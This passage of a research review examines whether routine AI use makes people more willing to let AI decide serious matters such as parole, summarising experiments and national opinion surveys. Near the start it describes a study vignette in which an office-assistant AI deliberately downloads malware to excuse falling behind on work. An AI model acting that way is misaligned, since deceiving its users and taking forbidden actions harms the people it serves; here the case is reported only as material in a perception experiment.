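Readers may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes than officials, so in a later study Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35 to 40 percent of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate on average. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77. It seemed to arise because participants thought algorithms were more alike than officials were, and it disappeared when the researchers told people that the systems had little in common. People who scored higher on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as readily. Learning how AI works may therefore not make experienced users choosier about it, unless they also learn how much systems differ.

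One AI's misconduct can also make people think worse of other AIs. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants read about an office assistant that either deliberately downloaded malware, to have an excuse for falling behind with its work, or downloaded ordinary software. In the first experiment, the malware story about a chatbot raised participants' rating of how likely chatbot assistants in general were to act immorally from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. The same story about a human raised the rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

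In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated how likely all AIs and all humans were to behave badly. Reading about one bad AI raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while reading about one bad human left the rating for humans almost unchanged, at 4.15 compared with 4.05. The "double standard" in the paper's title refers to this difference in how far opinion moved. Even after reading about a bad AI, participants still thought AIs less likely than humans to behave badly.

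Manoli and colleagues speculate that people don't yet have enough experience with AIs to form stable views of them or to tell different kinds apart. People have met hundreds of other humans, good and bad, so one more story does little to change their view of humans in general. If this explanation is right, routine use should gradually make people less inclined to blame all AI for one system's misconduct. Neither experiment tested this by comparing heavy users with light ones.

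Biswas and colleagues kept the assistant the same and changed the task, while Longoni and colleagues changed the system and kept the task much the same. Going from an email assistant to a parole score means changing both. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) comes closest to testing this, with a survey experiment on whether seeing one algorithm perform badly puts people off unrelated ones. According to Biswas and colleagues' account of the results, people who had seen one algorithm do poorly at a prediction task became less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the failure lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which would explain why it affects unrelated systems. However, their tasks were forecasts and categorisations, and being reluctant to use an algorithm oneself is quite different from objecting to its use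 on prisoners.

### Whether bad experience spreads further than good

None of these studies tested whether failures spread further than successes. Longoni and colleagues compared an algorithm's failure with a person's. Manoli and colleagues compared an immoral act with a neutral one and never described an AI doing something admirable. Biswas and colleagues showed people both good and bad performance, but they fitted a single straight line to the results, which assumes that a 10-point rise and a 10-point fall carry over equally. A proper test would give some people an assistant that exceeds their expectations, give others one that falls short by the same amount, and compare how much each group's view of a different system changes.

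Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) note in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* that earlier research shows people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than identical mistakes by humans. But a person can judge one system harshly without holding its mistakes against other systems.

There is also some evidence that people generalize too much from AI's successes. *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of a study that reports laboratory experiments in which people judged AI by what humans find difficult. They concluded too much from its failures at tasks that are easy for people and from its successes at tasks that are hard for people. Users of everyday assistants see many examples of both. A user who gets a fluent summary of a 40-page contract in seconds may overestimate how well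 AI could handle a prisoner's file, then may underestimate it when the same assistant miscounts the guests on a list.

The net effect on trust also depends on how often an assistant fails. If each failure lowers a person's general trust in AI three times as much as each success raises it, an assistant that is right more than three-quarters of the time would still raise that trust overall. Routine use of a reliable assistant could therefore make people more trusting even if each failure carries over to other tasks much more than each success does.

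### Trust over 21 medical cases

Experiments with more repetitions can show whether trust grows as people keep using a system. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from AI. The researchers deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the advice and rated it on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and willingness to act. They learned whether the advice was correct only after rating it.

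Repetition did not make participants more trusting. Average trust fell by 0.027 points per case, or about half a point over the whole series. The decline came from only one of the two sets of cases, in which trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over four correct recommendations, dropped to 3.56 at the first wrong one, in the fifth case, and ended at 3.21. In the other set, trust also dropped at the first wrong recommendation but showed no overall trend. Participants rated their trust before they learned the answer, so the drop at the fifth case must reflect something about that case or its advice rather than the discovery that the AI was wrong. The AI was also wrong more than half the time, which makes this a poor test of habituation, because the bad advice could easily have cancelled out any growing comfort with the system.

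For each additional point of trust that participants gave one recommendation, they gave the next about 0.27 points more. This is close to the carry-over rate in Biswas and colleagues' main analysis and has the same weakness. One person's successive ratings tend to resemble each other anyway, so Choudhury and colleagues don't treat the link as proof of carry-over.

The study's most useful result for the question of delegation is that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they gave them lower trust ratings on average. In a clinic, an AI could end up effectively making many decisions while the staff's trust in it stayed flat or fell. The cases were fictional and the sample was small, so the acceptance rate may not hold on a real ward.

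### What changes over time in the published experiments

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from 136 studies with more than 119,000 participants. Each result compares how people responded to AI with how they responded to a human doing the same job. On average, people responded slightly less favorably to AI, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. The gap was narrower in more recent publications, shrinking by 0.02 of a standard deviation per year of publication when other features of the studies were held constant. At that rate, an average gap would close in seven or eight years.

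The increase doesn't establish that people were getting used to AI, although Li and colleagues had predicted it on that ground. The trend compares studies from different years, with different participants, tasks and systems, and doesn't follow the same people over time. AI improved greatly over the period, and researchers may have begun to ask about different uses of it. Because each result is measured against a human alternative, the gap would also narrow if people had come to think less of human professionals. The meta-analysis could not examine participants' earlier experience with AI, which a test of habituation would need.

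The same analysis found larger differences between kinds of decision. Acceptance was 0.20 lower for tasks involving moral judgement, such as court decisions and hiring, and 0.34 lower when the AI carried out the task itself than when it gave advice. If acceptance kept rising by 0.02 a year, it would take about 17 years to close the gap between advising and acting. This calculation is not a forecast, but it shows how slow the trend is compared with people's preference for keeping AI in an advisory role.

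### Beliefs about accuracy and acceptance of AI decisions

None of these experiments measured whether people accept delegating serious decisions to AI. Biswas and colleagues' participants risked part of a small bonus on whether a sentence was grammatical. They made no decisions about other people, and the researchers didn't ask them whether AI should make such decisions. Longoni and colleagues' participants considered decisions with grave effects on strangers, but they rated how likely an algorithm was to make mistakes, and someone can expect mistakes from a system and still prefer it to a human.

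Even if trust carried over to parole decisions at the rate in the worked example, a gain of 3 to 5 points would change few people's answers. It would matter only to people who already rated the AI within 5 points of the accuracy they required, and not to those who object to AI decisions on principle.

Researchers could test the missing step, from everyday use to accepting AI in serious decisions, by randomly giving people a good or a bad assistant for everyday tasks and then asking whether they would accept AI in parole decisions at each level of control. To separate beliefs about accuracy from acceptance, they would tell half of each group how accurate the parole system was. A field experiment on algorithmic managers is closer to the parole case than the grammar and travel tasks are, because it concerns algorithms with authority over people.

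## Experiments on personal experience, information and support for AI in government

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, in which 75 percent of those who used generative AI were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with under 40 percent of those who didn't use it. The researchers acknowledge that workers who were already optimistic may have been more likely to start using it, a problem that random assignment avoids.

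In a field experiment published in the *British Journal of Political Science*, Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University randomly assigned workers to an algorithmic or a human manager. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), taking orders from an algorithm changed how people worked but not their opinions of AI in government, whereas reading about AI did change their opinions.

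### Working for an algorithm

In February 2023, Margalit and Raviv invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, to take part in a three-wave survey. In the first wave, they asked workers how much they supported using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for decisions such as granting parole, issuing restraining orders, approving visas, allocating food stamps and choosing where to put street lights. Since the algorithm would replace the human, the questions measured acceptance of delegation rather than of AI advice. Most workers were opposed, especially when the decision was a punishment.

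The workers then said whether they would prefer to catalogue short texts for $1 or rate the tone of comments for $3, a job advertised as suiting people who could see the bigger picture. Three days later they received a link to a page showing which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had decided. The experiment assigned both the job and the stated decision maker at random. Workers who got the worse job also read that the decision maker had found them less suitable for the better one. The two jobs were the same work under different descriptions, so any difference in effort could not be due to the work itself.

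For the second half of the experiment, which was part of the same job, each worker read eight comments by experts and rated their tone. Some read comments about AI, either seven favorable and one unfavorable or seven unfavorable and one favorable. The rest read predictions about fashion. Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked them about the policy decisions again, and 1,502 people completed this last survey. In its announcement, King's College London described this gap as "weeks", which makes the results look more durable than the experiment can show.

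*The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023) tested two competing predictions, both registered before data collection. One was that experiencing algorithmic decisions would increase support for using them in public policy, and the other was that the effect would depend on how the encounter went. The results supported neither prediction. The estimated effect of having an algorithm as boss ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on a standardized scale, depending on the statistical model, and was never statistically significant. Workers who were denied the better job by an algorithm did not become less supportive of AI in government, even when asked right after the task.

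Workers under the algorithm were, however, less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the job. "I don't believe the algorithm," one wrote. These reactions make it hard to argue that the experience was too trivial to have any effect.

### Workers who didn't notice

Some workers had missed or forgotten whether a person or an algorithm assigned them to the job. In the final survey, about 73 percent of those assigned by an algorithm correctly said so, while 10 percent of those assigned by a person thought an algorithm had done it.

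Researchers can deal with this in two ways. An intention-to-treat estimate compares everyone according to the group that chance put them in, whether or not they noticed. It keeps the groups comparable, but it dilutes any effect by including people who never registered the treatment. Dropping those people would be a mistake, because attentive workers may hold different views on AI from inattentive ones. A treatment-on-the-treated estimate keeps everybody in the comparison and then scales up the result:

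effect on those reached = difference in support between the groups / difference in the share of each group that the treatment reached

Suppose support is 3 points higher in the algorithm group, and 60 percent of that group noticed the algorithm while nobody in the other group thought there was one. The effect on those who noticed is then 3 / 0.6, or 5 points. This calculation assumes that the assignment had no effect on people who didn't notice the algorithm. Scaling up Margalit and Raviv's estimates this way necessarily made them larger, but they were still far from statistically significant.

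### How much the null result rules out

The study may have been too imprecise to detect an effect of having an algorithmic boss. Its largest estimate, 0.010, had a *t*-statistic of 1.351, which implies a standard error of about 0.007 and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.005 to 0.025. Reading eight short, favorable comments about AI raised support by 0.043 to 0.045 on the same scale, so the effect of an algorithmic boss could be anywhere from slightly negative to a little over half as large.

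That limit is fairly tight, but it applies to a single encounter with one algorithm, and participants had no time to get used to it. Workers might respond differently after a year of algorithmic assignments.

The encounter also differed from everyday use of AI. The woman with the email assistant gives it instructions and can ignore what it writes, but an algorithm judged these workers. This makes the null result more informative in one way, because being sorted by a machine is much more like a parole decision than having a letter corrected is. If experience carries over between similar situations, it should have done so here. But the workers got none of the convenience that might make people feel at ease with AI, apart from those who were pleased to get the better job.

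Margalit and Raviv suggest that a bad encounter with a hiring algorithm might affect opinion about governments using similar systems to hire staff, without affecting opinion about police patrols. Their experiment couldn't detect a change that narrow because none of the policy questions concerned hiring, the decision the workers had just experienced. They also consider that people may connect their own experience with policy but care more about what AI would do to society. Mutz's account, in which people don't connect the two, would explain the result too, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

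The 2023 results may also be out of date. Only 15 percent of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about three months earlier, and the researchers had excluded the platform's most active workers in case they knew too much about AI. By June 2026, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots, according to a Pew survey reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). People who use AI every day might connect a hiring algorithm with AI in government more readily than the workers did in 2023. They might also have firmer opinions, which one more encounter would hardly change. Finding out would require repeating the experiment.

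### What reading about AI changed

Reading comments about AI changed workers' support for its use in government, which having an algorithmic boss had not done. Those who read mostly favorable predictions were still more supportive several days later, and unfavorable predictions reduced support, but by less. Positive or negative comments about fashion made no difference, and comments about AI didn't affect opinion on unrelated policies such as background checks for gun buyers, so mood alone doesn't explain the results. Even workers who were sceptical at first became more favorable after reading about the benefits.

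The size of the change depended on the decision. Support for using AI to choose where to step up enforcement against illegal construction rose by 12 percentage points with favorable comments and fell by 8 with unfavorable ones. Views on using it for parole and restraining orders barely changed. Those decisions had the least support to begin with, and earlier research by Raviv suggests that people particularly want a human involved when a decision could do someone irreversible harm.

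The parole answers matter more than the average for understanding high-stakes delegation. An index that combines parole with street lighting can rise even if nobody has changed their mind about parole, so a headline about growing support for "AI in government" could be accurate but misleading. Information that shifted opinion by 12 points in one area had little visible effect on parole, where people had most to lose. A small shift on parole may have escaped notice, however, because one question gives a noisier measure than eight combined.

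The two treatments weren't equally relevant, so the result doesn't show that information always matters more than experience. The comments dealt with racial bias, accuracy and consistent judgement, which people might consider when deciding whether AI should allocate food stamps. Workers given the job assignment had to connect it to that decision themselves. A fairer test would convey the same fact in both ways, for instance by having some workers read that an algorithm treats equally qualified applicants differently while others watch it do so. People also get information from everyday use, such as when an assistant tells them about a train that doesn't exist, and an experiment that contrasts "experience" with "information" can obscure this.

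Information can also shift opinion on regulating AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies for adopting AI. Results like these make news coverage a more plausible rival explanation, since short messages were enough to change policy opinions.

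### Comparing AI with human officials

When Margalit and Raviv asked which comment was most convincing, 26 percent of the workers who had read favorable comments chose the one about AI's accuracy. Only 7 percent chose one about emotion or fatigue impairing human judgement. Pointing out human failings seems to be a poor argument for AI, but those failings may have more influence when people make the comparison themselves.

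Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring, once with AI making the decision and once with human recruiters. They randomized the order of the two questions. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people who had just considered AI were more worried about discrimination by humans, and people who considered human recruiters first expressed less concern about AI.

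This suggests that the spread of AI could raise acceptance even if people don't grow to like it or use it. Once AI is an obvious alternative, people may judge officials more strictly, which makes AI look better by comparison. Stoeckel warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* that this can happen even if the AI system is biased. Advocates of such a system could win support by emphasizing human prejudice, without showing that the system is fair.

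But the experiment measured expected discrimination, not acceptance. Answering a question about AI also prompts people to compare it with officials much more directly than using AI to plan a holiday does. It is unknown whether routine use leads people to make this comparison unprompted.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment from the spring of 2024 in which 1,491 members of a representative American panel read three short news items, one each on linguistics, medicine and dating. Half read about advances in AI and half about scientific advances that didn't involve AI. Trust in the AI advances was lower by 0.75 of a standard deviation in linguistics, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

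The gap was smallest in medicine, where mistakes can do the most harm, so people don't simply trust AI less as the stakes rise. But the news items differed in more than whether they involved AI. For dating, one group read about romantic relationships with chatbots such as Replika, and the other read about the role of hormones in love. Someone could trust the hormone research and distrust the chatbots without objecting to AI in general. The medical items, about an algorithm that detects cervical cancer and an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, were more alike, which may partly explain the smaller gap.

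The experiment also lacked a control group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether news about AI raised or lowered trust in AI. Its results therefore don't conflict with Margalit and Raviv's finding that favorable comments increased support. People can also trust a cancer test "based on the information provided", the question's wording, without agreeing to let the test decide who gets treated.

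### Trials that randomized chatbot use

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to use or not use a chatbot and then measured whether they thought AI should make high-stakes decisions. The closest trials measured general attitudes to AI or people's preferences for their own conversations.

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 trial with 1,041 British adults of working age who already had ChatGPT accounts. The participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms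 of it.

A single session with a useful tool shifted opinion about AI policy, although a single encounter with an algorithmic boss had not, perhaps because the tool's users benefited directly. The vast majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful, which suggests that they learned from good results rather than just getting used to it. They answered the policy questions in the same sitting, so the effect may not have lasted.

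Wanting fewer limits on AI is also different from accepting AI decisions, since a person can oppose restrictions on chatbots and still insist on human judges. The ChatGPT group wanted government to do more in one respect, training workers. The published version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), gives that result more prominence. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* cautions that such tools were still new in mid-2023 and that people may worry more about their own jobs as companies adopt them.

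Only one of these trials lasted long enough for people to form a habit. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic. Before and after the trial, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could choose both AI and a human. The table shows the percentage of each group that chose each option.

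| Assigned topic | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 | 43.2 | 82.6 | 72.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9 | 34.4 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| Non-personal | 20.2 | 19.0 | 83.1 | 81.6 |

The non-personal group's experience was the most like routine low-stakes use, and after a month its members were no more willing to take their troubles to AI. This is evidence against carry-over, even between uses that are much more alike than writing emails and deciding parole. The open-ended group's willingness did change, but nearly a tenth of its conversations involved emotional support, so some of its members had already tried the use they were asked about.

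The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the flat result for non-personal use could reflect a small effect that something else cancelled out. Before the trial began, 31.6 percent of one group already chose AI, compared with 20.2 percent of another. Random assignment rarely produces so large a gap in groups of this size. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and uneven dropout may have made the groups less alike. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but not for every other way in which those who stayed might have differed.

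Two shorter experiments in the same paper show that such results can easily mislead. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

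Their figures for the initial choices, however, suggest that most of the gap arose because people who talked to a human became less keen on AI. In the human group, the share preferring AI fell from about 62 percent before the conversation to 45.5 percent after it. In the AI group, it started at about 68 percent and rose by only 2 or 3 points. If something similar happens in everyday life, routine AI use might sustain a preference for AI mainly by reducing people's contact with the human alternative.

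Another report on the 28-day trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), covers loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. These outcomes suit a study of well-being, but adding a few questions about AI in parole or medical decisions would have shown whether a month of personal conversation affects acceptance more than a month of impersonal tasks.

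Two registered experiments might help fill the gap, though neither team appears to have published results. In *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, one group receives practical instruction in using AI while others read about its risks or opportunities, and the researchers then measure policy preferences. *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* suits the question better, because instruction is not the same as months of use. The researchers plan to randomly divide 12,000 people in Latin America into 20 groups, give the groups different AI tools and news reports, and track their attitudes for several weeks. This would let them compare experience and information within a single trial, provided the surveys ask about decisions as serious as parole.

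## Population surveys while everyday AI use spread

Most of the experiments on trust and support lasted minutes or days, and the longest lasted a month. National surveys cover several years in which millions of people started using AI for everyday tasks. If routine use made people much more willing to let AI decide serious matters, acceptance should have risen over those years unless something else lowered it.

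### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

The Swiss survey by Baumann and colleagues fits the question best because it measured how acceptable people would find it for AI to make seven specific decisions and how much control they thought humans should keep over each. It had 1,514 respondents in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers weighted both samples to match the Swiss population on age, gender, language region, education and political orientation.

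Acceptance of AI decisions fell between 2022 and 2023. On average across the seven decisions, the share of people who called an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 percent, and the share who wanted only humans involved rose from 18.0 to 25.5 percent. Support for delegation, which combines "AI only" and "AI decision with human oversight", fell from 37.9 to 32.7 percent, with most of the drop in the human oversight option. Support for AI that only advises hardly changed, moving from 42.1 to 40.6 percent.

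These averages combine decisions as different as granting parole and catching fake news, so the results for each decision are more informative. In the table, acceptance runs from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 5 (definitely acceptable), and desired human control runs from 1 (AI only) to 4 (human only).

| Decision | Result in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|
| Releasing a prisoner | Among the lowest acceptance in both years |
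| Stopping a patient's therapy | Acceptance fell from 2.13 to 1.83 among women and from 2.20 to 2.07 among men |
| Choosing whom to interview for a job | Among the lowest acceptance in both years, but support for AI decisions with human oversight rose from 17.7 to 20.1 percent |
| Making a medical diagnosis | Acceptance fell from 2.57 to 2.32 among women and from 2.94 to 2.80 among men |
| Granting a loan | Desired human control rose from 2.55 to 2.81 |
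| Setting an insurance premium | Desired human control rose from 2.33 to 2.58 |
| Detecting fake news | Much higher acceptance than for prisoner release, but more people rejected AI outright in 2023 |

Baumann and colleagues say in one place that acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven decisions, and in another that it fell significantly for five. They may have confused this count with the number of decisions over which people wanted significantly more human control, which was also five. Hiring was the only decision that more people in 2023 than in 2022 would let AI make under human oversight, and the increase was small.

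Some groups changed much more than others. The share of French speakers who wanted only humans to decide on stopping therapy rose from 30 to 56 percent, while among German speakers it rose from 28 to 32 percent. Differences in ChatGPT use seem unlikely to explain this gap. Baumann and colleagues suggest that French-language and German-language media may have presented AI differently, though they didn't analyse the coverage. Acceptance of AI diagnosis fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with the least education but barely changed among those with university degrees, from 2.97 to 2.92.

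The survey rules out a large rise in Swiss acceptance during the first months of the boom, but it is a weak test of whether routine use changes acceptance. By the second wave, 45 percent of respondents had tried ChatGPT and only 15 percent used it regularly, so most had no routine use that could have changed their views. The researchers' main analysis found that digital skills did not predict acceptance in either year, but it did not include ChatGPT use. Regular users could therefore have become more accepting while the other 85 percent became less so.

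### The United States in 2026

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers University, surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026. According to the university's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024, and 27 percent used AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without supervision who is hired, who gets a loan or a college place, who is paroled, or whose medical procedure comes first. For each decision, between 45 and 54 percent said AI shouldn't be used at all.

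People were more open to AI that only assists, as they were in Switzerland. For hiring, 34 percent would allow AI to help without making the final decision, and for parole, 26 percent would. These shares and the others don't add up to 100 percent, and some of the remaining people may have favored an AI decision that a human checks. That also counts as delegation, so "fewer than one in ten" applies only to the most extreme form. The Swiss figure for that form averaged 6.7 percent across the seven decisions in 2023.

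The announcement reports these answers only for 2026, so they show that acceptance was low after use had spread, but not whether it had changed since 2024. The announcement also doesn't separate frequent users' answers from other people's, which would be the most useful comparison for the habituation claim.

Some of that comparison follows from arithmetic. Suppose that 10 percent of adults would let AI decide parole unsupervised, and that all of them have used AI. Since users are 72 percent of adults, 14 percent of users (10 / 72) would accept it and 86 percent would not. The share of users who accept it would be lower if some supporters had never used AI. Daily users could be more accepting because they are a smaller group. If all the supporters used AI every day, 37 percent of daily users would be in favor.

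The same reasoning applies to outright rejection. Where 54 percent of adults want no AI at all in a decision, non-users can account for at most 28 points, because they are 28 percent of adults. At least 26 points must come from people who have used AI, so more than a third of them want it kept out of that decision. These limits hold regardless of what caused people's opinions, and they rule out the idea that trying AI leads most people to support giving it the final decision.

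However, a market research company recruited the participants online, using quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region, so they aren't a random sample of Americans. People who answer such surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other Americans, which would inflate the figure for use and perhaps the one for acceptance.

Wording affects the figure for AI use even more. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults from a randomly recruited panel and put chatbot use at 49 percent (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). At about the same time, 84 percent of respondents in another randomly recruited panel told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had used or interacted with AI in the past month, which could include getting a film recommendation or using a voice assistant. Pew's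 figure rose from 33 percent in 2024, according to the web version of its report (Pew Research Center, 2026), although Pew changed the question between the two surveys.

Pew also asked about AI in medicine in June 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60 percent of adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. More people were open to AI translating for patients than to any other task, and the fewest were open to it deciding insurance claims. Young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI would improve patients' health, even though they use chatbots more than older people do.

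### What separates users from non-users

In almost every survey, people who use AI a lot have a higher opinion of it than people who use it less. NORC, a research organisation, asked 1,090 American adults in November 2025 how much they trusted information from AI. According to its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80 percent of daily users trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 73 percent of weekly users, 56 percent of occasional users and 20 percent of people who never used AI.

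NORC concludes that familiarity appears to build confidence. That may be true, but distrust of AI also gives people a reason not to start using it. Six in ten of the non-users surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues named lack of interest as a major reason they didn't use chatbots, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. Because these attitudes kept people from using AI, use can't have caused them.

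Income and education also complicate the comparison. In the first wave of the Rutgers project, in late 2024, people with higher incomes and more education were more likely both to use AI and to trust it, according to Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*. In NORC's survey, 61 percent of people with a bachelor's degree trusted information from AI, compared with 41 percent of those with no more than a high school education. A lawyer may use AI more than a warehouse worker does but trust it more for reasons unrelated to use, such as better experiences with institutions.

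The gap between users and non-users also depends on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, from February–March and June–July 2026, and groups respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. "Heavy" users had used it many times or almost every day, and "light" users had used it at most a few times. The table shows the percentage of each group that agreed.

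| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research (Feb.–Mar.) | 31 | 52 | 72 |
| AI will make government services more effective (Feb.–Mar.) | 12 | 17 | 36 |
| AI will be good for the United States (June–July) | 9 | 14 | 29 |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security (June–July) | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July) | 71 | 70 | 63 |

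Heavy users expected more benefits from AI, but they expected just as much damage to privacy and were almost as likely to want more regulation. Their answers on privacy suggest that familiarity does not make people more favorable toward AI in every respect. Similarly, 48 percent of daily users in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

The question on government services is the most relevant to delegation. Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect an improvement. Some of that gap reflects uncertainty, because 31 percent of non-users gave no definite answer, compared with 11 percent of heavy users. Expecting better services also doesn't necessarily mean accepting AI decisions, because a better service could be a faster website for renewing a driving licence.

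Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports wider gaps. In the Morning Consult poll it describes, of 1,501 adults in May 2026, daily AI users differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. On Annenberg's question about the country as a whole, heavy users were 11 points more positive than the public. Annenberg's heavy group includes people who use AI less than daily, which may explain part of the difference. A later survey can't check the size of either gap unless it defines "users" the same way.

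Comparing the same usage group across two survey waves can also mislead, because its membership can change. Between spring and summer, the share of Annenberg's heavy users who thought AI would be good for the country rose from 23 to 29 percent. But heavy users also fell from 38 to 34 percent of adults, and the share of all adults who held that view barely moved, from 17 to 18 percent. The least enthusiastic heavy users may have become light users, which would raise the share among those who remained without anyone changing their mind. Chance may also have contributed, because each group contained only about 500 people.

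### An earlier finding about familiarity

Researchers found similar gaps before chatbots became popular. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) analysed surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 on support for self-driving vehicles, surgery performed by AI, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence. In 2020 they also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on whether the person used AI at home or at work, thought of themselves as using algorithms when a service such as Netflix suggested films, and could answer two questions about how AI works.

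High familiarity, compared with low, was associated with 9 percent more support for self-driving vehicles, 10 percent more for AI surgery and 6 percent more for cyber defence, but with no significant difference in support for weapons. The parts of the familiarity score that measured use accounted for most of this association, while the knowledge questions did not predict support. People who said they used algorithms to choose films and music were more supportive of AI surgery, making this one of the few surveys to link a trivial use of AI to acceptance of a dangerous one.

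But the question about films was a poor measure of use. Two people could watch the same suggestions every evening and answer differently if only one of them thinks of Netflix as using an algorithm. The link may therefore reflect awareness of AI, or a willingness to describe oneself as an AI user. The knowledge questions may also have been too hard to reveal any effect of understanding, as Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge.

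They also tested the effect of experience with delegation. People who use ride apps such as Uber already let someone else drive, so letting a machine drive should be a smaller step. More than 60 percent of people who had used such apps before the pandemic supported self-driving vehicles, compared with 42 percent of those who had not. A large difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and familiarity with AI. This fits a narrow version of carry-over, in which accepting one way of being driven makes people more open to another. Nearly everyone relies on a surgeon for surgery, but people were no more supportive of AI surgery than of self-driving vehicles. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that choosing a ride every week is different from being forced to rely on a surgeon once or twice in a lifetime. Parole and credit decisions are more like surgery in this respect.

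According to the paper's subtitle, familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt", but the evidence for contempt is weaker. It rests partly on the idea that people who already do a task themselves resist automating it. People without a driving licence supported self-driving vehicles more than drivers did (2.52 against 2.37 on a four-point scale), but only 123 people had no licence and the difference was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that people were usually more willing to approve of a technology as policy than to use it themselves. For parole, this implies that a survey of people who don't expect to go to prison will overstate how many would accept an AI decision about their own release.

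Although people who were more familiar with AI were more supportive of most of the uses studied, national support for most of them fell slightly between 2018 and 2020. The share of Americans who supported autonomous weapons fell from 40.7 to 31 percent, and the share who supported AI in cyber defence fell from 57.6 to 47.3 percent, according to the companion study *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*. Average support for AI surgery also fell, and the small rise for self-driving vehicles was not significant.

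### Changes that use cannot explain

Opinion about AI has changed quickly in several places where differences in use can't be the reason. In the Rutgers survey, about 46 percent of American adults were confident that AI would act in the public interest in both 2024 and 2026, but confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Nearly equal shares of Democrats (50 percent) and Republicans (49 percent) used chatbots in Pew's February survey. The change of president in January 2025 and the new administration's closeness to AI development are much more likely causes than two years of everyday AI use, such as drafting emails.

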